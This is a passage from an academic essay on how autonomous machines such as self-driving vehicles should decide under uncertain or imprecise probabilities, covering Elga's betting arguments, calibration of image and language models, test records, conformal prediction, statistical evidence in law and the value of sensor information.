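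The fact that people have these preferences does not make them reasonable. The encyclopedia also reports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that people are suspicious of the urn out of habit, because in real life anyone who offers a bet may know something they don't. Such suspicion would be a poor reason for caution on the road, where usually nobody has arranged the objects to trick the vehicle. Some experiments also find these preferences less often than researchers have assumed.

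Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives an example with no opponent. A doctor thinks that two patients each have a 2/3 chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support this figure for one patient, but the evidence for the other is contradictory, and 2/3 is only the doctor's best guess. Expected utility theory requires the same recommendation for both if their circumstances are otherwise alike. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second patient.

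A doctor can reasonably be more cautious when a probability is a guess than when it is well supported, at least if "more cautious" means ordering another test. A defender of single probabilities can agree, because another test is more likely to change a guess than a well-supported figure. The disagreement is about cases in which no further test is possible. The most plausible reason for caution in those cases is that the doctor would have to defend the treatment to the patient. "We have treated thousands of people like you, and two in three had the disease" is a better defence than "the tests disagree, and this was my guess". For the same reason, it matters to people on the road whether a vehicle's maker has evidence for its 0.9.

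### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that intervals fail as a guide to action. Let H be a claim for which your probability is anywhere from 10% to 80%, say that it will rain tomorrow. You know that someone will offer you two bets, one straight after the other, and that you will learn nothing about H in between:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

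If you accept both bets, you gain $5 whatever happens, so rejecting both would be irrational if you care only about money. You do not have to accept both, since someone who is nearly certain of rain does better with Bet B alone. A person with a single probability for H never rejects both, because she accepts A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But on a permissive rule, you may reject A because H could be 80% likely, and then reject B because H could be 10% likely.

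Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The midpoint rule has you bet as if H were exactly 45% likely, so you would pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd for it to support a price of exactly $45. You could instead narrow your interval to fit what you have already done, so that rejecting A commits you to thinking H at least 60% likely. But then putting on a rain poncho should make you confident of rain. Or you could plan to accept B after rejecting A. Elga replies that B has the same payoffs whether or not you were offered A earlier, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently. He concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities.

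Elga later acknowledged a gap in the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that someone who follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead will not reject both bets. Mahtani sets out the numbers in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016). If you have accepted A, you would also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee you 5, while A alone is worth −5 in the worst case. If you have rejected A, you would also reject B, because B alone is worth −7.5 in the worst case, while taking neither bet is worth 0. You can foresee this when someone offers you A, so you are in effect choosing between both bets, worth 5, and neither, worth 0, and you take both.

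The same numbers could arise for a program that dispatches ambulances. Suppose a casualty is on one bank of a river, and the probability that it is the north bank is between 0.1 and 0.8. An ambulance is worth 15 on the right bank and −10 on the wrong one, where it can't reach other patients. Sending one ambulance to each bank is therefore certain to be worth 5, but a program that applied the worst-case rule to each ambulance separately would send neither. Designers who use the rule must therefore apply it to whole plans rather than to individual acts.

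Mahtani does not think this reply succeeds, because it requires you to predict your own later choice, and she argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable and therefore unpredictable ways. Permissive rules already have this difficulty, because they leave open what you will do about B. The objection seems less serious for a vehicle, though, because its makers can set both the interval and the rule in software and work out in advance what the vehicle will do.

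A more troubling problem, which Elga mentions in the errata, is that the worst-case rule can require an agent to give up value to avoid relevant information. The following example adapts Roger White's puzzle about a painted coin. Suppose the vehicle knows that the way is clear with a probability of 0.9, and the loss is 3. Proceeding is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A roadside signal is about to show green or red. If its wiring is correct, green always means that the way is clear and red that a person is there. If the wiring is reversed, the colours mean the opposite. The vehicle has no idea whether the wiring is correct or reversed. Once it has seen either colour, the probability that the way is clear may be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how likely the wiring is to be correct. Under the worst-case rule it then brakes, for a value of 0. A vehicle that foresaw this would sacrifice as much as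 0.6 in value to avoid looking at the signal.

The vehicle has more information after it looks, but its interval is much wider. A narrow interval is therefore not a reliable sign of plentiful evidence, though people tend to read it as one. A sensible designer would have the vehicle ignore the signal until someone had tested the wiring, but the vehicle cannot do that if it applies the worst-case rule after looking.

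Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that intervals can be defended without the worst-case rule. They think Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they defend rules that merely permit someone to refuse both bets, and they point out that reasoning like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which is hard to believe. They may be right about belief, but such a rule could let the program send nobody to help the casualty by the river.

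Even if Elga is right, his conclusion leaves some room for intervals. It concerns perfectly rational agents, and he notes that his arguments don't count against theories of how imprecise probabilities should guide non-ideal agents. A vehicle with limited data and a fraction of a second to decide is a non-ideal agent. He also allows that two people with the same evidence may rationally hold different exact probabilities. If one manufacturer settles on 0.97 and another on 0.99, their vehicles will act differently when the loss is 50, and a regulator who considers both figures reasonable will still have a range instead of a single probability.

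### More confidence for higher stakes

The rules so far apply the same interval to every decision. Under the worst-case rule, someone who knows nothing about the colours in an urn would use the interval 0 to 1 for both a $1 billion bet and a $1 bet, which seems much too cautious for the small bet. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it can be used in the decision. The 2019 article defends this by arguing that tools should suit the task, since it would be pedantic to demand great confidence for trivial choices and irresponsible to rely on hunches when many lives are at stake.

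The proposal has two parts. In place of one interval, the decision-maker has a series of them, each containing the last. A small interval gives a precise judgement held with little confidence, and a larger one gives a vaguer judgement held with more. A function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient then assigns one of these intervals to each decision, with higher stakes never getting a smaller interval. Any of the rules for intervals can be applied to the result. With the worst-case rule, the value of an act f is

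V(f) = the lowest EU(f) for any probability p in D(f)

where D(f) is the interval that the cautiousness coefficient assigns to f.

Suppose two vehicles both have a best estimate of 0.99 for the probability that the way is clear. The first has a lot of data, and its highest-confidence interval is only 0.985 to 0.995. The second has little data, and its highest-confidence interval is 0.8 to 1. If the best estimate is enough when the possible loss is 3, both proceed. If a possible loss of 50 requires the highest-confidence interval, the value of proceeding is calculated from the interval's lower end. It is 0.985 − 0.015 × 50 = 0.235 for the first vehicle, which proceeds, and 0.8 − 0.2 × 50 = −9.2 for the second, which brakes. Expected utility based on the best estimate would have both proceed at this loss, since 0.99 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49.

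The loss of 50 both raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.980 and widens the interval, which might seem to count the stakes twice. Hill would answer that these are separate judgements. L measures how bad a collision is, and the cautiousness coefficient measures how willing we are to rely on beliefs we are not sure of. Two people can agree on L but differ on the coefficient. Hill's Ann and Bob hold exactly the same beliefs about an urn, and neither is mistaken about it, but for a bet of $1 billion Ann uses the interval 0 to 1 and Bob uses 0.25 to 0.75. For public decisions, Hill wants experts to supply the series of intervals and policymakers to set the coefficient, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decision to others.

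The width of an interval depends partly on the caution of whoever reports it, which affects how we read Lundgren's two intervals. Hill points out that even a million draws from an urn strictly exclude only the probabilities 0 and 1. To report anything narrower, someone must decide which remaining values to leave out. Two companies with the same data could therefore report 0.99 to 1 and 0.8 to 1 just because one is bolder. A regulator that rewarded the narrower interval would then be rewarding boldness, so it has to fix the level of confidence at which companies must report before it compares their intervals.

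Climate scientists already label their estimates with levels of confidence. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025), a set of slides, quotes a 2021 assessment of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C. It rates warming between 2.5 and 4°C as likely, with high confidence, and warming below 5°C as very likely, but with only medium confidence. A planner deciding on flood defences can see which of these judgements is firm enough to rely on.

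For machines, the difficulty is judging how large the stakes of a decision are. Take a delivery robot with a best estimate of 0.9, a most confident interval of 0.7 to 1 and a loss of 3. The stakes of a single encounter with an unclear object are low, so the robot may use its best estimate, which makes proceeding worth 0.6. But its maker is deciding for a million such encounters. If those stakes require the wide interval, proceeding is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 per encounter in the worst case, or −200,000 in total, and the maker should program the robots to stop. The maker's view seems the right one to take here because the unknown frequency is the same for every robot. If it is really 0.7, further encounters will repeat the error rather than average it out.

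## What entitles a machine to claim 0.99

A manufacturer could make its vehicle report 0.99 for every object on the road by changing one line of code. The number is useful only if the way is clear 99% of the time when the vehicle reports it. To check this, somebody has to compare the vehicle's reports with what was actually there.

### Stated and observed frequencies

A machine is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 99 in 100 of the claims it makes at 0.99 are true, 80 in 100 of those it makes at 0.8, and so on. Suppose engineers record what two vehicles claim about 12,000 unclear objects each, and then look at the objects:

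| Stated probability that the way is clear | Objects | Actually clear, vehicle A | Actually clear, vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 (0.80) | 780 (0.78) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 (0.90) | 850 (0.85) |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 9,900 (0.99) | 9,500 (0.95) |

Vehicle A is calibrated, but vehicle B is overconfident and is right only 95% of the time when it states 0.99. If hitting a person is a loss of 50, the threshold for proceeding is about 0.980, so both vehicles drive on whenever they state 0.99. Driving on is worth 0.49 on average for A, as in the last section, but 0.95 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 for B.

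Researchers often reduce such a table to a single figure, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases. For B it is (1,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.05 + 10,000 × 0.04)/12,000, or about 0.039. Errors in near-certain estimates barely affect this figure, although they matter most for dangerous decisions. If a vehicle assigns a probability of 0.999 to the path being clear and is right 99% of the time, the gap is only 0.009, but people are in the way ten times as often as its estimate implies. With a loss of 500, proceeding would seem to be worth about 0.5 but would actually be worth about −4.

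A machine can also be calibrated with little information. In the first section's example, 20 of every 1,000 unclear objects were people. A vehicle with its cameras covered could assign every object a 0.98 probability of not being a person and be perfectly calibrated. With its cameras uncovered, it could assign 0.91 to the 108 blurred images and about 0.989 to the other 892, and still be calibrated. At a loss of 50, the vehicle has to brake for everything when its cameras are covered, because 0.98 is just below the threshold. When they are uncovered, it brakes only for the blurred images and gains 882 − 10 × 50 = 382 per 1,000 objects.

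A machine can be well calibrated overall and still make serious errors about a particular group. Suppose vehicle A made 9,000 of its 10,000 claims at 0.99 by day, when 36 of the objects were people, and 1,000 at night, when 64 were. In total, 100 of the 10,000 objects were people, which matches the 1% error rate that the vehicle claimed. But it was right 99.6% of the time by day and only 93.6% at night, when driving on was worth 0.936 − 0.064 × 50, or about −2.3. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) warns that errors in opposite directions can offset each other in this way within groups that nobody thought to check.

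A stricter standard, multicalibration (*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, 2017), requires accurate predictions for every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes it as practically infeasible when a program sorts cases into more than a few classes. Multicalibration also requires data on each group. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited leading programs for detecting skin cancer and found that they often overstated the risk and had calibration problems on new datasets. But one dataset contained so few patients with darker skin that the audit by skin tone covered only the two lightest of six types.

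A program may be calibrated for every group and still predict the wrong thing. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* describes a medical score that predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, so the score understated how much care they needed. A vehicle maker could make a similar mistake by recording the path as clear whenever a human labeller saw nobody in the image. If the program and the labellers both miss people in dark clothes, the records will show no error.

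### How well current systems do

A well-known 2017 study found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image programs were underconfident. It compared six programs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. ConvNeXt, one of the newer programs, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, because its stated probabilities were too low. An older program, the Vision Transformer, was right less often (81.8%) but had a calibration error of only 0.038.

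Engineers can often correct such errors with little effort. Temperature scaling, for example, makes all of a program's probabilities more or less extreme using a single number, fitted on photographs set aside for the purpose. It cut the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues then tested the programs on photographs degraded by fog, blur and other faults at five levels of severity. The correction helped at the mild levels, but for a program called EVA it raised the error at the severe levels, by 0.034 at the highest. Poor images tend to raise a program's confidence relative to its accuracy, and the newer programs' initial underconfidence had partly offset this. A manufacturer that removes this underconfidence using pictures from clear days may therefore leave its vehicles overconfident in fog.

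Researchers can ask a language model for a probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but whether they were overconfident or underconfident depended on how hard the questions were. One task was to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated chance was 34.2%, compared with 9.6% from life tables. For a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

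ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, while five models did worse than the honest guesser. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but these were the two models tied at 0.103, so the difference is negligible. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

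Neither study shows much about how far to trust a claim of 0.99. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) offers more relevant evidence, from questions about folders of financial documents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those 123 answers were right. For Anthropic's Fable 5, confidence in the same range averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of 97 answers were right. Someone relying on stated confidence alone would therefore have trusted the less accurate model more. The evidence is limited because the study used only 41 questions, each asked several times, and an audit of the grading program found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the program marked answers.

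The gap between a model's stated confidence and its success rate can be much larger on tasks at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that passed an audit, its average estimate was 0.617, but it solved nine, or about 0.103. It solved three of the eight it rated between 0.8 and 0.89, and failed at the only one it rated 0.9. Still, a problem it solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time. That could help a mathematician choose which problem to try first, but not a vehicle that has to compare the probability itself with a threshold.

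The errors also differ between models and between users. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that when models were asked to name the author of a text, the Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash claimed 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models' answers in English with their answers in 13 other languages. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average outside English, and confidence mostly fell by less, so a Swahili speaker may get less reliable answers without any sign of it. These results don't show how well calibrated a different model will be on a different task. Researchers have to measure that, but according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), they often present new models without doing so.

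### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a vehicle reports that the way is clear in each of n independent trials, and is right every time. If each such report has probability p of being true, the probability of a clean record is p^n. If p^n is 5% or less, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle's reliability is at least p, because a less reliable vehicle would have had an even smaller chance of a clean record. For p = 0.8, 14 trials are enough, since 0.8^14 is about 0.044, but 13 are too few, since 0.8^13 is about 0.055.

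| Claim supported at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 14 |
| At least 0.99 | 299 |
| At least 0.999 | 2,995 |
| At least 0.999999 | about 3 million |

For high values of p, the number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. Moving from the wider of Lundgren's two ranges to the narrower one takes only 285 more trials. But if a fleet must have no more than a 1 in 100 million chance of error in each decision, as in the earlier example of a million decisions, it needs about 300 million trials. A vehicle that fails once in 299 trials has support only for "at least 0.984", and would need 473 trials in total, with no further error, to support 0.99.

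These numbers assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the vehicle. Three hundred images of the same plastic bag are closer to one trial than to 300. The manufacturer must also report every test. If it tries 20 versions of its program, each right exactly 99% of the time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one completes 299 trials without an error.

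The trials also have to test whether the vehicle notices people, so each one needs a person, or a convincing dummy, on the road. If only 1 unclear object in 1,000 is a person, a vehicle with covered cameras that always reports "clear" has a 74% chance of passing all 299 trials. Its reports are true 99.9% of the time, but it would drive over anyone who was there. If a vehicle notices all of 299 people, that supports the claim that it notices at least 99 in 100. Supporting the same claim for wheelchair users would take 299 trials with wheelchair users.

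The 95% in "at least 0.99 at 95% confidence" means that a vehicle with a true frequency below 0.99 would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This differs from the range of 0.99 to 1 in the last section, which contained the probabilities that the vehicle's makers could justify for the way being clear on a particular occasion. The chance that a vehicle that has passed is below 0.99 also depends on which vehicles take the test. Suppose 10,000 designs take it, of which 9,900 are right 98.5% of the time and 100 are right 99.9% of the time. About 108 of the worse designs and 74 of the better ones will pass, so most of the designs that pass fall short of 0.99.

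Turning the test result into a degree of belief requires a prior opinion about the vehicle. Someone who initially considered every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely would be about 95% sure, after 299 clean trials, that the true frequency was above 0.99. This matches the tester's 95% because of that starting assumption, which would be strange to make about the 10,000 designs.

A record from one set of conditions may be of little use in another. If a vehicle has passed 299 trials in dry weather and 14 in snow, its maker can claim at least 0.99 in dry weather but only 0.8 in snow. Pooling the trials would hide this difference. Suppose the vehicle is right 99.7% of the time in dry weather and 85% in snow. If it snows on one trip in 22, as in the tests, the vehicle will be right about 99% of the time, but in a month when it snows on half the trips, that falls to about 92%. A software update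 can also make old trials less useful, because they tested a different program.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way of getting a guaranteed error rate from a program whose probabilities may be badly calibrated. Instead of one answer, the program gives a set of answers that is meant to include the right one. For a guarantee of 99%, one common version works as follows:

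1. Engineers collect 999 images with known labels, from the conditions of use, that the program did not train on.
2. For each image, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the true label. A high score means that the truth would have surprised someone who relied on the program.
3. They put the scores in order and take the 990th smallest. Say it is 0.97.
4. For a new image, the program lists every label with a score of 0.97 or less, which means every label to which it gives a probability of at least 0.03.

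If the program gives a blurred object a 0.91 chance of being a bag and 0.09 of being a person, it lists both. If it gives a sharper image 0.99 and 0.01, it lists only the bag, and the vehicle can go on. The guarantee holds because the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, so the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list includes the true label if that rank is 990 or lower, which has a 99% chance of happening.

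The guarantee is only an average over all images, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the lists can be systematically correct less often than promised for one group and more often for another. Suppose that 2% of the objects the vehicle meets are people, and that the program leaves "person" off the list for half of them but always lists the right label for everything else. The list is still correct 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99% of the time, as promised.

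The guarantee also may not hold for the cases in which the vehicle drives on. If every object is either a bag or a person, a list that includes both is always correct. In 1,000 images, the program might list both 900 times and only "bag" 100 times. All ten errors that the guarantee allows could be among those 100, in which case the vehicle would be right only 90% of the time when it drove on.

A 99% guarantee for each image, given everything in it, would be better. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees like this are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), a method that gave one would have to return an infinitely large set whenever the inputs vary continuously. A program asked how far away an object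 was, for example, could only answer that it might be at any distance. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar result by another route. The difficulty is that no two road scenes are exactly alike, so nobody has a frequency for any particular one.

Engineers can still get guarantees for large groups, for example by repeating the four steps separately for people and for objects, or for day and night. Each group then needs its own labelled images, and with fewer than 99 of them, the program could meet a 99% guarantee only by listing every label every time. Smaller groups bring the guarantee closer to the individual case but leave fewer images for each group. Recht (2025) notes in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the problems in which statistical methods outperform experts are those where people evaluate individual predictions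 and decisions only on average. Someone harmed by a single decision may want a better justification than an average.

### Ten people with tickets

Suppose 1,000 people are watching a match in a stadium, and we know that only 10 of them paid, but not which 10. John is in the crowd, so the probability that he got in without paying is 0.99. A machine that fined the whole crowd would be right about 990 of the 1,000 people, so its figure of 0.99 would be perfectly calibrated. Yet most people think it would be wrong to punish John on this evidence, even if they would accept a videotape that made his guilt equally probable.

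Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference by asking what would have happened if John had paid. The videotape would probably have shown him paying, and the court would not have convicted him. The attendance figures would have been the same, and he would have been fined anyway. In their terms, a belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Lottery tickets show the same difference. If your ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, you do not know that it has lost until you see the results. If you read in a newspaper that it lost, you do know, even if misprints are common enough to leave a one in a million chance that it won.

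In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith uses the idea of normality that also underlies his account of negligible risks. He thinks evidence of guilt should make innocence abnormal, meaning that innocence would need an explanation. If a videotape shows John climbing the fence but he had in fact paid, there must be some explanation, such as a forged tape or a man who looks like him. If the evidence is only statistical and John turns out to be one of the ten who paid, there is nothing to explain, because ten people did. One difficulty is that, on Smith's view, a DNA match fails this test when the police found the suspect only by searching a database. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if this is right, virtually no other evidence used at trials passes either.

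The obvious reply is that courts should care about getting verdicts right, not about whether their beliefs have some further quality that interests philosophers. Enoch and colleagues accept much of this reply. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on evidence of the philosophically better kind, or one that is less likely to convict an innocent person. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, a charge they develop in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise doubts that considerations about knowledge, apart from accuracy, show that statistical evidence is insufficient for legal responsibility.

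Enoch and colleagues instead defend courts' suspicion of statistics by pointing to its effect on behaviour. They extend an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of a defendant's character. If a ticket costs $20 and the machine fines everyone $500, people who buy a ticket lose $520 and people who climb the fence lose $500, so nobody has a reason to buy a ticket. A fine can deter people only if their behaviour affects whether they are fined.

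How bad each kind of error is cannot explain the difference between the attendance figures and the videotape. Someone who thinks a wrongful fine is more than 99 times as bad as letting a guilty person off can refuse to fine John on the attendance figures, but must then also reject a videotape that leaves a 1% chance of error.

The risk to innocent people does differ. Suppose that in a second stadium, 500 of the 1,000 people paid, and a camera at the gate flags 99% of those who did not pay and 1% of those who did. It flags 495 guilty people and 5 innocent ones, so each accusation is again 99% likely to be correct. But someone who paid has a 1% chance of being wrongly fined in this stadium, compared with 100% in John's. Parents who want a legal system that rarely convicts the innocent care about this risk, and the figure of 0.99 does not reveal it. So someone who believes that only accuracy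 matters can still object to the machine that fines everyone.

If the same camera had been at the gate of John's stadium, it would have flagged about 980 guilty people and, on average, 0.1 innocent ones. In this case, evidence about individuals is also more accurate in every sense. Even a seating plan would help. Suppose nine of the ten people who paid sat in the front row, which has 20 seats. The probability of guilt would be 11/20, or 0.55, for anyone in the front row and about 0.999 for everyone else. If John had paid, he would probably have been in the front row, and the machine would have given him 0.55. Evidence can therefore track the individual to different degrees, and better statistics sometimes improve that tracking. However, the person who paid and sat elsewhere is worse off, because the machine is now even more confident that he had not paid.

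Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl apply the distinction to software in criminal courts. They raise problems for programs such as COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, when the predictions rest on bare statistics. If 80% of people with a certain age and record reoffend, a program that uses only these facts will give 0.8 to everyone in that group, including those who never reoffend. By contrast, they argue that results from software that analyses crime-scene DNA can sometimes count as evidence about the individual on Smith's account, even in the database searches that Smith himself thought did not provide such evidence.

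A court that rejects such software must still decide whom to release, and a judge who relies on experience is also generalising from other defendants. Recht reviews a century of studies, starting with parole predictions in the 1920s, that support statistical methods over expert judgement. If the judge has no better evidence about this defendant, ignoring the software may only replace one generalisation with a less accurate one. The objection is strongest when better evidence was available but nobody collected it, or when the purpose is to punish someone for a past act, because a prediction that ignores what he did cannot show that he deserves punishment.

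The vehicle does not accuse anyone, and people readily accept statistics in decisions that do not involve blame, such as a doctor's choice of treatment. If the vehicle brakes because people often lie down on a particular stretch of road, it wrongs nobody. But if it drives on only because people are rare there, without responding to whether someone is there, it will hit anyone in the way, just as the machine in the stadium fines everyone who paid. So before a vehicle may proceed at 0.99, its maker should have to show both how often its reports of a clear road are true and how often it detects a person in front of it.

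## What it costs to be more certain

To make a vehicle detect people more reliably, its maker usually has to give it more inputs, such as another camera, a better map or a connection to a database. These inputs have drawbacks, which do not always fall on the people the inputs protect. This trade-off is central to Lundgren's input-selection problem, because the inputs a machine needs may be ones its makers should not use.

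### Recognising a grandmother

Lundgren's main illustration is the vehicle that wrongly spares a child because it cannot tell grandmothers from other adults. Engineers could add a simple program that checks whether an image shows an old woman. The program would make mistakes in both directions, because some grandmothers are in their forties and many old women have no grandchildren. Or the vehicle could recognise faces and look each person up in a database of family records. This might work very well if the database were complete and the recognition fast, but every vehicle would then belong to a single surveillance system that could follow anyone who went outdoors.

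The grandchildren case illustrates a more general problem, though hardly anyone thinks that having grandchildren should decide who survives a crash. A machine often can't observe the property that matters and has to infer it from other information. It may then have to choose between harmless clues that are unreliable and reliable ones that are dangerous to collect. Machine learning doesn't avoid this, because a learning program also needs data that predict the property. Lundgren does not claim that every machine has the problem, since a chess program, for example, can take in the whole board without harming anyone.

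### Money, transparency and privacy

The simplest cost is money. Somebody has to pay for each sensor and for processing its data. Lundgren says little about this, except that comparing costs with benefits is itself a moral exercise, whatever rules the analyst follows. Car buyers pay for the sensors in their cars, and they have a selfish reason to buy equipment that protects passengers but much less reason to buy equipment that protects people lying in the road. A maker that fits only what sells will therefore protect pedestrians too little.

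Lundgren's argument about transparency is more open to challenge. More inputs generally make a model larger, and researchers usually regard a more complex model as harder to interpret. They measure complexity by, for example, the depth of a decision tree or the length of the conditions in a rule. Lundgren concludes that adding inputs tends to make a system less transparent. This matters for explainability, the ability to understand a decision or its justification, and for traceability, the ability to follow a decision from input to output. A defendant needs an explanation to appeal against a decision, and crash investigators need to trace what went wrong.

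Lundgren offers this only as a rule of thumb, and there are clear exceptions. A program that judges distance from ordinary photographs may need millions of numerical settings that nobody can interpret. If engineers add a sensor that measures distance directly, they might replace much of that program with the rule "brake if anything taller than 20 centimetres is within stopping distance". The vehicle would then have one more input but be easier to understand. If the program is already too large for anyone to follow, another sensor will hardly make it harder to understand. Lundgren also grants that people may need to understand the result rather than the model.

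Even where transparency and accuracy really conflict, transparency should not always take priority. Lundgren cites London's argument that putting explainability before accuracy in medicine can harm patients by leaving diseases undiagnosed. He replies that there is still a trade-off to evaluate, and that a doctor who strongly disagrees with a program's finding may need some explanation of it. Both points seem right, so we should probably ask who needs to understand a decision, and when. A pedestrian doesn't need an explanation while the vehicle is braking, but her family may need one after a crash.

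Loss of privacy is the most serious of these drawbacks in the grandmother case. Keeping sensitive data out of the machine is not enough because, as Lundgren points out, harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive facts. Researchers have used people's "likes" on Facebook to predict their political leanings, their sexuality and whether their parents separated before they were 21. Someone who has such predictions can use them for manipulation or blackmail. Vehicles also record passers-by, who get no benefit from them and have no practical way to refuse, even if the passengers are asked for consent.

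How much an input reduces privacy depends on what happens to the data. A vehicle that checks an image for people and deletes it a second later is much less dangerous than one that matches faces against a database and stores the results. Deletion is only a partial safeguard, since a company could end it with a software update and a government could order the company to do so. Lundgren therefore wants makers to consider abuse and accidental misuse as well as the intended use. Some inputs give more certainty with little loss of privacy. For example, a sensor that registers body heat can help to show that somebody is there without showing who they are.

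### What a sensor is worth

To decide whether an input is worth collecting, a machine's makers need to know how much it would improve the machine's decisions. Decision theorists call this the value of information and calculate it as the expected utility of deciding with the information minus the expected utility of deciding without it.

If a vehicle is moving slowly enough for a collision to count as a loss of 50, it should proceed only when the probability that the way is clear is at least about 0.980. Based on past counts, that probability is 0.9. Proceeding would then be worth −4.1, as in the last midpoint-rule example with this loss, so the vehicle brakes, for a value of 0. With a flawless sensor, it would proceed in the 90% of cases where the way is clear and brake in the rest, for an average value of 0.9. The sensor is therefore worth 0.9 per object.

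Real sensors make errors. Suppose a thermal camera reports "clear" in 95% of the cases where the way is clear and in 1% of those where a person is there. The probability that the way is clear and the camera reports this is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the probability that a person is there and it still reports "clear" is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. After a "clear" report, the vehicle can be 0.855/0.856, or about 99.9%, sure of the road, so it should proceed. Otherwise it brakes. The camera is worth

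0.855 × 1 − 0.001 × 50 = 0.805

Suppose the maker instead considers a cheap radar that also reports "clear" in 95% of clear cases but does so in 30% of occupied ones. A "clear" report then raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.855/(0.855 + 0.03), or about 0.966. This gain in certainty is worth nothing, because 0.966 is still below 0.980 and the vehicle brakes whatever the radar reports.

The same sensors have different values when the loss is different:

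| Loss L | Flawless sensor | Thermal camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.835 | 0.255 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.805 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss is 3, the vehicle would proceed without any sensor, for a value of 0.6, so even a flawless sensor can add only 0.3. If the loss is 1,000, the thermal camera is worthless too, because its 99.9% certainty (99.88% before rounding) is just short of the threshold. So the same equipment could be worth buying for one kind of vehicle but not for another.

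The value also depends on which sensor the vehicle already has. If it has the thermal camera, replacing it with a flawless sensor adds only 0.095 at a loss of 50. Suppose a needless stop costs 10 cents and the vehicle meets 10,000 unclear objects in its lifetime. The thermal camera is then worth $805, and a flawless sensor would be worth $95 more.

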